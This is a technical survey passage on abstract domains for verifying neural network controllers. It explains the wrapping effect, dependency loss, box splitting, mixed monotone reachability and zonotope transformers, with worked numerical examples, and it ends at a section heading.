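# Abstract domains for verifying learned controllers: precision against cost

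## How one set can stand for every run of a controller, and why that set grows

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as the height and tilt of a small aircraft, and outputs an action, such as a thrust. Because the network is trained, nobody has written down the reasons for its choices, and good behaviour in trials does not show what it will do in a state that no trial visited. Formal verification uses a program to try to prove mathematically that the system stays safe from every starting state in a given region.

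A region of starting states holds infinitely many states, and each begins its own run. Verifiers usually handle this by computing with sets, keeping at every moment one geometric shape that contains all the states the system could be in. A box is the simplest shape and takes the least computation. More flexible shapes follow the true states more closely but take more computation. Researchers have built verifiers on many of these shapes and still disagree about which are precise enough to justify the extra computation.

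### The sampled loop and the claim about it

The network and the physical system it controls, called the plant, form a closed loop because each action changes the state, which in turn affects the next action. A digital controller runs this loop in rounds. In each round, a sensor measures the state, the network computes an action, and the actuator holds that action fixed while the plant moves until the next measurement. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, study two plants at ten rounds a second. One is a quadcopter confined to a vertical plane, whose state has six numbers (two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change). The other is a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright, whose state has four numbers. Their controllers run a few steps of gradient descent instead of evaluating a network, but the loop is otherwise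 the same. The analysis covers the first five seconds, or fifty rounds.

In symbols, one round takes the state x(t) to

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

where π is the network, f is the plant's motion over one period, and w(t) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, of which the engineer knows only a bound. The reachable set X(t) contains every state that the loop can be in after t rounds, over all starting states in the initial set and all permitted disturbances.

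A safety claim usually combines a goal set to reach with a forbidden set to avoid. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, require that X(N) lie inside the goal set at the final round N, and that X(t) not intersect the forbidden set at any earlier round t. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use a slightly weaker goal condition, which requires each run to enter the goal set at some round, but not necessarily the same round for every run. The horizon of a claim is the number of rounds it covers, or the time they take.

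Claims that cover only the moments of measurement do not rule out a vehicle hitting a wall between them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers the whole period by adding the held action to the state as an extra coordinate, with a rate of change of zero, and following the enlarged state continuously until the next measurement.

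Simulation is the obvious alternative, and it is very good at finding faults because one bad run refutes the claim, but it cannot prove the claim. Testing a hundred values for each of the quadcopter's six coordinates would already take a trillion runs, and the points between the grid lines would remain untested. Disturbances make matters worse, because even a single starting state has infinitely many possible continuations. An engineer could fill the gaps with a bound on how quickly neighbouring runs drift apart, so that each simulation covers a small ball of starting states. But that is already an argument about sets, and it needs the kind of guaranteed bound that verifiers compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that good test results alone do not amount to a guarantee in driving, robotics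 and power systems.

### Enclosures, domains and transformers

An enclosure is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, though it may also include states the system never reaches. A verifier starts from the initial set, computes an enclosure of everything the loop can reach from it in one round, and uses that enclosure as the starting set for the next round. If every enclosure up to the horizon avoids the forbidden set, then every run avoids it up to the horizon too.

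The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s for computer programs. An analysis executes the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, it might keep only the sign of each number. The signs of two factors determine the sign of their product, so multiplication loses no information about sign. But the sum of a positive and a negative number could have either sign, so the analysis has to allow for both.

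Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, describes an abstract domain as a small algebra, often packaged as a software library. It has a way of describing properties, and it has transformers that give the effect of each instruction on those descriptions. For a controller the properties are statements such as "the state lies in this box", and the instructions are the arithmetic operations of the network and the plant. A transformer T# for an operation T is sound if

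T(S) ⊆ T#(S)

for every shape S in the domain. When each transformer in a chain is sound, the whole chain is sound. So programmers can write one transformer per operation, once, and the verifier then handles any network and plant built from those operations. Tightness does not carry over in the same way. Each transformer in a chain may give the smallest possible shape for its own operation while the chain as a whole gives a shape that is far too large.

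Every bounded set has a smallest box around it, so each operation on boxes has a best transformer, which returns the smallest box around the true image. Some domains lack this property. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because adding another side can always make the polygon smaller.

A run of the verifier ends in one of three verdicts, which are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" in the tool that Li and colleagues describe. "Verified" means that the enclosures prove the claim. For "falsified", the tool has to produce an actual starting state whose run breaks the claim. An overlap between an enclosure and the forbidden set is not evidence of a fault, since the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches. "Unknown" means that the enclosures touch the forbidden set but nobody has found a bad run. Either the search missed a fault, or the claim is true and the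 enclosure is too large, which is a false alarm. Trapiello and colleagues call the guarantee one-sided because success on the enclosure carries over to the system, while failure allows no conclusion. Set propagation without a search for bad runs has only two verdicts, which Goubault and Putot (2024) give as "proven true or unknown" in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*.

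Even a better tool could not do away with "unknown" for computer programs in general. Cousot points out that the interesting questions about programs are undecidable, so an automatic tool must sometimes run forever, miss an error, or raise a false alarm. This argument is weaker for a controller with a fixed horizon. If the activations are ReLUs (the function max(0, x)) and the plant is affine, the loop over fifty rounds is a piecewise-linear function, and an exact answer exists in principle. However, Akinwande and colleagues report that solvers which encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables take only whole values, do not scale to large networks. Verifiers therefore remain sound but raise some false alarms, and most of the research goes into reducing these without adding computing time.

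Soundness is relative to the model, so a proof that assumes the wrong mass for a quadcopter does not cover the real one. Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Because a computer rounds its results, a rigorous tool has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the set still contains every reachable state.

### What a domain has to be able to do

The arithmetic in the network is simple, being mostly weighted sums followed by activation functions. The plant is less tidy. In the quadcopter of Le and colleagues, the horizontal force is

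−F (tanh u₁ + tanh u₂) sin θ,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two control inputs, θ is the tilt and F is the greatest thrust of one propeller. One line thus calls for a smooth saturating function, a sum, a sine and a product. The cart and pole add a division, whose denominator is proportional to 4/3 − m cos²θ, with m the pole's share of the total mass. The verifier has to show that this quantity never includes zero before it may divide. Here that is easy: the pole makes up one eleventh of the mass and cos²θ lies between 0 and 1, so the expression stays between about 1.24 and 1.33 whatever the angle. With boxes, the full set of operations looks like this.

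| Operation | Where it occurs | What a box verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Network layers, linear plants | For each output, the sum of the worst cases of its inputs |
| ReLU | Network | Both bounds, each cut off at zero |
| tanh, sigmoid | Network, saturating actuators | The function's value at each bound |
| Product | Plant | The smallest and largest of the four products of bounds |
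| Sine, cosine | Plant | Values at the bounds, and ±1 if a peak or trough lies between |
| Range of a quantity | Everywhere | The stored bounds |
| Overlap with a forbidden set | Avoid claims | Comparison of bounds, coordinate by coordinate |
| Inclusion in a goal set | Reach claims | Comparison of bounds, coordinate by coordinate |

Boxes remain in use because none of these operations takes more than a few machine instructions per number, and a box in n dimensions needs only 2n numbers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026) builds its verifier around these savings, enclosing the result of every round in a new box so that the next round needs little computation. The paper's controllers suit this method because they divide the input space into finitely many cells, which spares the verifier much of the work of bounding activations over continuous regions.

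Richer shapes involve trade-offs between the rows of the table. A shape that passes through affine maps without loss may need a lot of computation for the inclusion test, while one with an easy inclusion test may fit a product badly.

### The wrapping effect

The square of all points (x, y) with both coordinates between −1 and 1 becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. The diamond's tips lie on the axes at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest axis-aligned box around the diamond has half-width √2 and twice the diamond's area, so half of the box consists of points that the rotation never produces.

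If the verifier keeps this box and rotates it by another 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has half-width 2. The true square has now turned by 90 degrees and lies exactly on its original outline, with half-width 1. Each step multiplies the box's half-width by √2. After eight steps the square has made a full turn, while the box has a half-width of (√2)⁸ = 16 and covers 256 times the square's area.

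This growth is called the wrapping effect. It happens even though every box in the sequence is the smallest that contains the rotated version of the one before, because a box cannot represent the set's tilt. At every step the verifier adds four corners of unreachable points, and at the next step it has to follow those points too.

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) derives a growth factor of cos α + sin α for a rotation by an angle α of up to 90 degrees. Shorter steps increase the total growth over a full turn, even though each one tilts the set less. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees inflates the box by a factor of 16, while sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees inflate it by a factor of 72. As the steps get shorter, the factor for one turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. Faster sampling normally improves control, but it also makes the verifier re-box the set more often.

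A linear map with matrix A multiplies the half-widths of the box by |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries. In the long run, the true set grows or shrinks with the eigenvalues of A, and the box with those of |A|. Neumaier gives a matrix with entries 6.2, −3.8, 6.3 and −3.7, under which distances in the long run at most double at each step, while the error bounds grow tenfold. Over ten steps, distances grow by a factor of about a thousand and the bounds by a factor of about ten billion. The box can grow even when the loop converges. Suppose each round turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth, starting from a square of half-width 1. After twenty rounds the true square has a half-width of 0.012, but the box, which grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 each round, has a half-width of 11.8.

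Network layers cause the same wrapping, because a weighted sum is also a linear map. Goubault and Putot show this on a layer with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, that computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Both outputs range from −3 to 3, so the smallest box that contains them has area 36. The true image is a tilted rectangle of area 16. The box includes points the layer can't produce, such as (3, 3), which would need x₁ = 3, outside the input range.

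The effect was known long before neural networks, from validated integration, the branch of numerical analysis that computes guaranteed bounds for the solutions of differential equations. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, credit the first observation to Ramon Moore in 1965. Moore's method advanced an interval enclosure through time in short steps. Each step first computed a rough bound valid for the whole step, then used it to cap the error in a tighter bound for the step's end. His standard example of the effect was a differential equation whose solutions circle the origin. A small rectangle of starting points rotates without changing shape, but the widths of its computed enclosure grow exponentially.

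The first remedy was to let the box turn with the solution. In the parallelepiped method, the program stores a matrix and a box without multiplying them out, so a linear motion changes only the matrix. Only the small errors from each step have to be fitted into the tilted shape. This completely solves the problem of the rotating square. The method fails when the motion stretches one direction more than another, because the parallelepiped flattens into a sliver that must become much longer to enclose even a small error. Neher and colleagues say this breakdown is usual. In the 1980s, Rudolf Lohner instead replaced the sliver at each step with a rectangle whose longest edge lies along the sliver's longest edge. The rectangle adds some area each time, but its edges stay at right angles, so the frame never collapses. Rihm considered Lohner's program AWA, which is built on this idea, the best-known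 and most sophisticated descendant of Moore's method.

Runs of AWA that Neumaier reports give an idea of how much turned frames help. On a stable linear system with two variables, the program took 160 steps in 0.08 seconds and finished with bounds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide. On a nonlinear system whose solutions circle periodically but pass through an unstable zone on each lap, it kept an accuracy of 0.01 for about twenty laps from one starting point, but for only about one lap from another that was closer to the unstable equilibrium. Both runs began from a single exact point, so only approximation and rounding errors made the enclosures grow. Part of that growth is real, since nearby solutions separate in the unstable zone. But the solutions stay bounded forever, and the enclosures' bounds ended up thousands of units away from them.

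### A loop in one dimension

A second kind of loss needs no rotation, and one dimension is enough to show it. The following loop will serve as the running example for every domain. The state is a single number x, which starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons,

u = −0.5 (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)),

and the plant adds the action to the state: next x = x + u.

This is easy to solve by hand. The second neuron is off when x is positive, and the first passes x through; their roles swap when x is negative. The bracket equals x in both cases, so u = −0.5x and the next state is 0.5x. After one round the reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5]. Its width halves every round, so after ten rounds its half-width is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

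A verifier that uses boxes computes an interval for each operation in order. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1] and u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the intervals for x and u gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval, even though the true set shrank by half. The box grows by the same factor every round, so after ten rounds its half-width is 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7.

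The verifier loses precision only in the final addition, where it adds the action to the state. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is exactly the range of the controller's output over [−1, 1], so an open-loop check, which covers only the network, could not improve on it. The next state could reach 1.5 only if the action were +0.5 at x = 1, but this controller outputs −0.5 there. The verifier stores a range for x and a range for u but doesn't record that x determines u, so it has to allow for every combination.

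We call the loss of such a link dependency loss, which interval analysts know as the dependency problem. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with the fraction x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true range is 1/2 to 2/3, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as different variables and returns [1/3, 1]. If the fraction is rewritten as 1 − 1/(1 + x), x appears only once and interval arithmetic gives the exact range. The running example could be rewritten just as easily, but there is usually no such formula for a network with thousands of neurons.

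Neumaier singles out one form of the problem, cancellation, in which two large quantities nearly cancel but interval arithmetic adds their widths. This happens in feedback control because the controller measures a deviation and applies an action that cancels part of it. In the running example, a controller with gain k, so that u = −kx, leaves a true state of (1 − k)x, while the box grows by a factor of 1 + k. A gain of 0.1 multiplies the true state by 0.9 and the width of the box by 1.1. Raising the gain to 0.9 makes the controller far better, since the true state is then multiplied by 0.1, but the width of the box is multiplied by 1.9. More generally, if the plant on its own would multiply the state by a, the box shrinks only when |a| + |k| is below 1, which requires |a| to be below 1. Boxes alone can therefore prove that this kind of loop contracts only if the plant would settle without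 a controller.

The example also shows that a result of "unknown" may tell us little about a controller. If the controller's sign is changed, so that u = +0.5x, a state of 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, and reaches 57.7 after ten rounds. The box verifier still computes the range [−0.5, 0.5] for u, and therefore the same enclosures as before. The claim that |x| never exceeds 2 within ten rounds is true of the first controller and false of the second, but the enclosure crosses the limit in the second round for both. Simulating one run from x = 1 shows that the second controller violates the claim, but no number of simulations can prove that the alarm for the first is false.

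### Two losses, and what feedback does to them

In the rotating square, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each new coordinate, because x and y occur only once each in the sum. The error comes from the box shape, and even a perfect box transformer for the whole step would return a half-width of √2. In the running example, the true set is an interval, which the domain represents exactly, so a perfect transformer for the whole round would return [−0.5, 0.5]. The error there comes from composing several transformers, even though each is the best available for its own operation.

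The table gives the half-width of the smallest box around the true set, next to the half-width that the verifier computes.

| Rounds | Rotating square, true | Rotating square, re-boxed | Running example, true | Running example, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0.0039 | 25.6 |
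| 10 | 1 | 32 | 0.00098 | 57.7 |

Neumaier treats wrapping as a special case of dependence, which is right over several steps. After the first rotation, both coordinates depend on the same starting point, but the new box around the set does not record this. The distinction still matters when choosing a domain, because better arithmetic within a round can repair dependency loss while keeping the boxes, but wrapping calls for another shape or less frequent re-boxing.

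Feedback compounds both kinds of precision loss. In an open-loop check, the verifier passes through the network and incurs these losses only once, so the answer may well still be usable. In a closed loop, the output of each round is the input of the next, so the losses multiply from round to round. The two kinds of loss also multiply each other. Suppose the state in the running example has two coordinates, each with its own copy of the controller, and the plant rotates the result by 45 degrees after adding the action. The true set still halves in width every round, but the box grows by a factor of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. After ten rounds, the half-width of the box is roughly 1,845, compared with 0.001 for the true set.

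The factor can also change from round to round. If the running controller had a third neuron, ReLU(x − 2), that neuron would always be off, because it switches on only above 2 and no true state exceeds 1. But the box reaches 2.25 at the second round. From then on the neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign within the box, and the verifier has to allow for whatever it might add. Bounds on sines and products in the plant also become looser as the range widens. An enclosure that is too large forces the verifier to analyse the controller in regions the system never visits, where training may have left its behaviour arbitrary.

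Trapiello and colleagues attribute much of the trouble in existing verifiers to the handover between tools. A common design uses one program to bound the network and another to move the plant. Each is accurate in isolation, but if they exchange only a set of possible actions, the link between state and action is lost at every handover, as it was in the running example. Akinwande and colleagues describe the same design as a trade-off, since it scales better on the network but requires reasoning across two separate descriptions. Their own method joins all the rounds into one computation, which preserves the links from each time step to the next but is much larger to bound.

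A verifier can keep using boxes but make them smaller by splitting the initial set into pieces and following each piece separately. This limits how far apart the impossible combinations of state and action can lie. Alternatively, it can use a shape that can express how the action u depends on the state x, which requires handling more numbers in every round.

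## Keep the sets simple and cut them into pieces

Researchers who stay with boxes argue that computing time should go into analysing more sets, not more elaborate ones. Pushing a box through a network takes only about twice as long as running the network once, so a verifier can analyse many small boxes instead of one large set with a more complex shape. Small boxes also lose less precision than large ones.

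### One box through one network

For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, it is convenient to store the box as a centre c and a radius r, the vector of its half-widths. The layer's output then lies in a box with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like any other input, while the radii add up without cancelling.

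ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease, so the bounds after the activation are its values at c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. Functions that both rise and fall need a few cases, as Xiang and Johnson (2018) show for the bell curve e^(−z²) in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. If the interval contains zero, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is the function's value at the endpoint farther from zero.

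A box therefore needs two matrix products per layer where the network needs one. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) reports an average of two operations for each ordinary one. Graphics processors (GPUs) already do this kind of arithmetic for neural networks, and they can process many boxes in parallel because the boxes don't interact. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) reports timings for a car model with four state variables and a network controller. A single box took 0.011 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.018 seconds on a GPU, but 1,296 boxes took 11.1 seconds on the ordinary processor and only 0.2 seconds on the GPU.

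Richer domains are harder to fit onto this hardware. Analyses that relate neurons to one another produce large, mostly empty arrays, with blocks whose size changes from layer to layer. Singh, Sarita and colleagues had to design a new storage format for these arrays in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). Across the eight analyses they tested, a direct translation into array code ran thirty times slower on average than their optimised version.

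Boxes also require very little of the plant model. The immrax toolbox takes an ordinary program for the plant's motion and replaces every basic operation, such as a product, a sine or a square root, with its interval version. A chain of sound transformers is sound, so the result is sound for any formula built from these operations. To test whether a box lies inside a goal box, the verifier makes two comparisons per coordinate, or twelve in total for the quadcopter.

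Fast analysis is not yet fully rigorous, though. PyRAT can round its bounds outward to cover rounding errors, but only on a CPU, and Harapanahalli and colleagues state that immrax does not bound these errors at all.

### What splitting does to the running example

In the running example, a single box around [−1, 1] grew to [−1.5, 1.5] in one round. Suppose that the verifier instead cuts the interval into pieces of width h and carries each piece through both the network and the plant. For a piece [a, a + h] to the right of zero, the action lies between −0.5(a + h) and −0.5a, so the next state lies between 0.5a − 0.5h and 0.5a + h. The rightmost piece has a = 1 − h, which gives an upper bound of

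0.5 + 0.5h.

The first term is the true answer, and the second is the remaining dependency loss. The verifier still combines the state at one end of a piece with the action for the other end, but the ends are now only h apart.

Two pieces (h = 1) give a bound of 1, just enough to prove that |x| ≤ 1 is preserved. Four pieces give 0.75. After each round, the verifier can draw one box around all the images and split it again. Two pieces per round are enough to prove that |x| never exceeds 2 within ten rounds, the true claim for which a single box raised a false alarm. For the controller with the wrong sign, the bound after one round is the true value, 1.5, for any number of pieces, so splitting does not hide the fault.

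However, the verifier has to keep splitting. Although the centre of each piece halves in each round, as it should, the radius still grows by a factor of 1.5, as the single box's did. The table compares splitting in every round with splitting only the initial set.

| Pieces | Bound after one round | After ten rounds, split every round | After ten rounds, split only at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
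| 1 | 1.5 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.0091 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 0.563 | 0.0032 | 3.6 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

If the verifier splits only at the start, it needs 29 pieces to prove |x| ≤ 2 over ten rounds and 1,663 over twenty.

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, prove for networks in general that splitting the input set into small enough pieces gives any desired precision. They define the excess width as the width of the computed output box minus the true width, and show that it is at most γ times the width of the input box. Here γ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices and the greatest slope of the activation, counted once per layer. Halving the width of the pieces therefore halves this bound. But γ can be large. It is 1,024 for five ReLU layers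 whose weight matrices each have norm 4, so guaranteeing an excess width below 0.01 requires pieces about 0.00001 wide. The actual error is often much smaller than the bound.

Derivatives can make the bounds converge faster as the box shrinks. If the interval J contains every slope of f on the box and c is a point in the box, then f(x) lies in f(c) + J(x − c) for every x in the box. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares the two rates. The error of plain interval arithmetic shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, while that of the derivative form shrinks with the square of the width.

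In the running example, interval arithmetic on the slopes shows that the slope of a whole round lies between 0 and 1 on [−1, 1], so one box is enough to prove that |x| ≤ 1 is preserved. The slope is exactly 0.5 on either side of zero, so splitting the box at zero gives the exact answer. The derivative form may do worse than plain interval arithmetic on some boxes. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1, plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 0.04, while the derivative form gives −0.08 to 0.08.

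### The price in many dimensions

Four pieces were enough to show that one state contracts. With n such states and four pieces per dimension, the verifier has to process 4ⁿ boxes. The six states of the quadcopter require 4,096 boxes, twelve states require about 17 million, and twenty require more than a trillion. The GPU in the car experiment processed about 6,500 boxes per second. At that rate, six states would take 0.6 seconds, twelve would take 43 minutes, and twenty would take more than five years, even if a box with more coordinates took no longer than one with four. A GPU a thousand times faster could handle only about five more dimensions in the same time.

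If the n loops were separate, an engineer could verify each one on its own, with 4n boxes in total. But a network normally reads all the states together, so the pieces have to cover combinations of states.

### From bisection to a doubled system

In 2018, Xiang and Johnson published a method for verifying closed loops with neural network controllers, and they knew of no earlier one. The method cuts the network's input set into a uniform grid of boxes, passes each box through the network layer by layer, and gives the combined set of actions to a separate program that computes how the plant's state changes. On a small network with two inputs and seven hidden neurons, 100 boxes took 0.06 seconds and 2,500 boxes took 0.38 seconds.

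This design tightens the range of actions but does not restore the link between state and action, because the plant program receives all the states and all the actions together. It would not help in the running example, where a single box already gives the exact range of actions. Splitting helps there only if each piece of the state set goes through the plant's step with its own actions.

Uniform grids also put boxes where they are not needed. Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to decide which boxes to bisect, and bounded the output of a network model of a two-jointed robot arm with 397 boxes instead of 16,384. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies adaptive splitting to closed loops.

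The current form of the approach is mixed monotone reachability, which immrax implements. It treats the box itself as something that moves. In continuous time, a run can leave a box only by crossing one of its faces. A verifier therefore only has to move each face outward at least as fast as any state on that face could move. If the closed loop follows x′ = f(x), the lower bound of coordinate i changes at the rate

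min fᵢ(z), over all z in the box whose i-th coordinate is at its lower bound.

The upper bound changes at the maximum rate over the opposite face. This turns a system with n states into an embedding system with 2n states, the n lower and n upper bounds. The rate of each bound depends on the other bounds and on the bounds of any disturbance. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that one trajectory of the embedding system encloses every run of the original. The exact minimum is rarely available, but any sound bound on it is enough.

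Mixed monotone theory takes its name from monotone systems, in which raising one state never lowers the rate of change of another. In such a system, without disturbances, the runs from the lowest and highest corners of the box enclose all other runs that start in it. The theory extends this to other systems by separating the influences that raise a rate from those that lower it.

A continuous version of the running example, x′ = u, shows why it helps to bound the action on each face separately. The upper face of the interval [−s, s] is the single point x = s, where the action is −0.5s, so the interval shrinks at exactly the true rate. A verifier that used the range of actions over the whole interval would have to allow for an action of +0.5s at x = s, and its interval would grow.

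With more than one state variable, a face contains many states, so the link between state and action matters again. The method therefore uses linear bounds, which come from another domain. CROWN, a network verifier, bounds each network output above and below by linear functions of the inputs that hold within the current box. The method substitutes these functions into the plant's equations and adds up the coefficients before taking any worst case.

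Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the effect on a system with a linear controller:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The verifier looks for boxes around the origin that no run can leave. If it uses only the overall range of u, it finds none, even though the system is stable with or without the controller. If it bounds u separately on each face of the box, it can confirm boxes whose width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.25 times their width in x₂. Substituting the controller into the plant equations before computing bounds raises the upper limit to 2.5, because x₁ affects x₂′ with a coefficient of 1 through the plant and −3 through the controller. Bounding these effects separately adds their magnitudes to get 4, although the combined coefficient is only −2.

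Linear bounds take more computation than boxes. For k layers of M neurons, the computation grows as k²M³ for CROWN and as kM² for a plain box pass, and the verifier calls CROWN at every integration step. The method also goes beyond boxes by tracking linear relations within each step, but it discards them at the end of the step and stores only a box.

This approach can still scale well when no splitting is needed. Jafarpour and colleagues analysed a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 states in 2.4 seconds when they bounded the network on each face, and in 46 seconds with the linear substitution. POLAR, a tool that carries polynomials instead of boxes, took 71 minutes, although its version of the problem left out the disturbances and the limits on acceleration. But only the leading vehicle had a network controller, with four inputs, and the analysis covered 1.5 seconds of motion.

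### Long horizons

Jafarpour and colleagues note that because the enclosure has to remain a box, even a perfect bound on every face can leave an error proportional to the size of the initial set. In their tests on a car model, the basic version of the linear substitution was more accurate over short periods but lost its advantage over longer ones, because the growing boxes loosened the bounds on the plant's derivatives. They verified three benchmarks from a 2022 competition for closed-loop verifiers, but could not verify the others because of "large time horizons and excessive over-approximation buildup".

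One of the three successes, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, needed more than a box. Jafarpour and colleagues also tracked bounds on the sum and difference of two coordinates, which add slanted faces that cut off the box's corners.

In the latest round of the competition, the tool immrax analysed every benchmark without the sampling that the original problems specify, because it supports only controllers that update their action continuously (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Its developers entered two algorithms, one that propagates boxes and a newer one that propagates polytopes, whose faces can point in any direction.

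## Keep linear dependencies: zonotopes and linear bounds

Splitting has to be repeated in every round, and the computation it requires multiplies with every dimension. Other researchers prefer to store how the action depends on the state. A linear dependence captures much of what feedback does, because a controller that cancels part of a deviation usually does so roughly in proportion to it. They argue that tracking linear dependencies takes a polynomial number of multiplications and no optimisation solver, and that it removes at once an error that boxes can only reduce gradually.

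### A centre and a list of generators

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₚgₚ, with every εⱼ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre and the vectors gⱼ are the generators. The numbers εⱼ, often called noise symbols, represent unknown quantities. A box is a zonotope whose generators each lie along one axis. Adding or tilting generators can produce other polygons or polytopes, all symmetric about their centres.

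An affine map x ↦ Wx + b sends the centre to Wc + b and each generator gⱼ to Wgⱼ, and the resulting zonotope is exactly the image of the original set. Boxes needed the absolute values |W|, which prevented terms with opposite signs from cancelling. In the Goubault and Putot example from the first section, the layer has outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the input box has generators (2, 0) and (0, 1). The layer maps these to (2, 2) and (−1, 1), which span the tilted rectangle exactly, without the corners that the box added. Zonotopes also represent the rotating square exactly, because each step only rotates its two generators, so the set never grows.

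Coordinates that share a noise symbol stay linked. To find the range of one coordinate, the verifier adds up the absolute values of its generator entries, but it does this only when it needs a range, and the stored set keeps its links. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the claim is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the analysis has found

y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2, y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The separate ranges, −7 to 3 and −3 to 3, overlap, so they don't prove the claim. Subtracting first gives y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which lies between −4 and 0, so the claim holds. The tool PyRAT adds a layer to the end of the network to do such subtractions. Any claim that bounds a weighted sum of coordinates takes equally little computation to check. Testing whether one zonotope lies inside another is much harder, which matters for claims without a time limit.

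### The strip around a ReLU

A ReLU whose input keeps one sign throughout the enclosure is linear there, so its transformer either copies the generators or sets them to zero, with no loss of precision. An unstable neuron, whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, is not linear over that range. The transformer therefore encloses its graph between two parallel lines of slope λ.

For λ between 0 and 1, the highest line that stays below the graph is y = λx, which touches it at the kink. The upper line has to clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Clearing the right end takes a vertical gap of (1 − λ)u, and clearing the left end takes −λl. The first gap shrinks as λ rises and the second grows, so the strip is narrowest where they are equal:

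λ = u/(u − l), with a gap of −ul/(u − l).

The output is then the middle line of the strip plus one new generator for the distance to either edge:

y = λx + μ + μ ε_new, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, works this out for an input between −1 and 1. The slope is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, so y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new. The error symbol is new because the true value could lie anywhere in the strip.

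This transformer gives a looser output range than the box one. Its output ranges from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. A flat strip, with λ = 0, gives the correct range of 0 to 1 but drops the link to x. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) observes that such domains generally have no single best transformer, because the candidates are not comparable. To deal with this, PyRAT always runs boxes alongside zonotopes and keeps the tighter range for each neuron.

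Smooth activations work the same way, except that every neuron adds a generator because the activation is never exactly linear. For tanh, Trapiello and colleagues use the smaller of the slopes at the two ends of the input range. For inputs between −1 and 1, that slope is 0.42 and the error is at most 0.34 in either direction.

### The running example again

The state starts as x = ε₁. Both neurons are unstable, with inputs between −1 and 1, so

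ReLU(x) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂ and ReLU(−x) = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃.

Their difference is ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, and the controller multiplies it by −0.5. Adding the state gives

next x = ε₁ − 0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃,

which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The coefficient of ε₁ is exactly the true one. What remains of the error comes from the two kinks.

The verifier can now discard the generators and start the next round from the interval alone. The interval still shrinks by a quarter every round, to 0.056 after ten rounds, while the unsplit box grew to 57.7. One zonotope per round does as well here as four boxes per round. It proves that the loop contracts and that |x| never exceeds 2, a claim on which the single box raised a false alarm.

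### Generators accumulate

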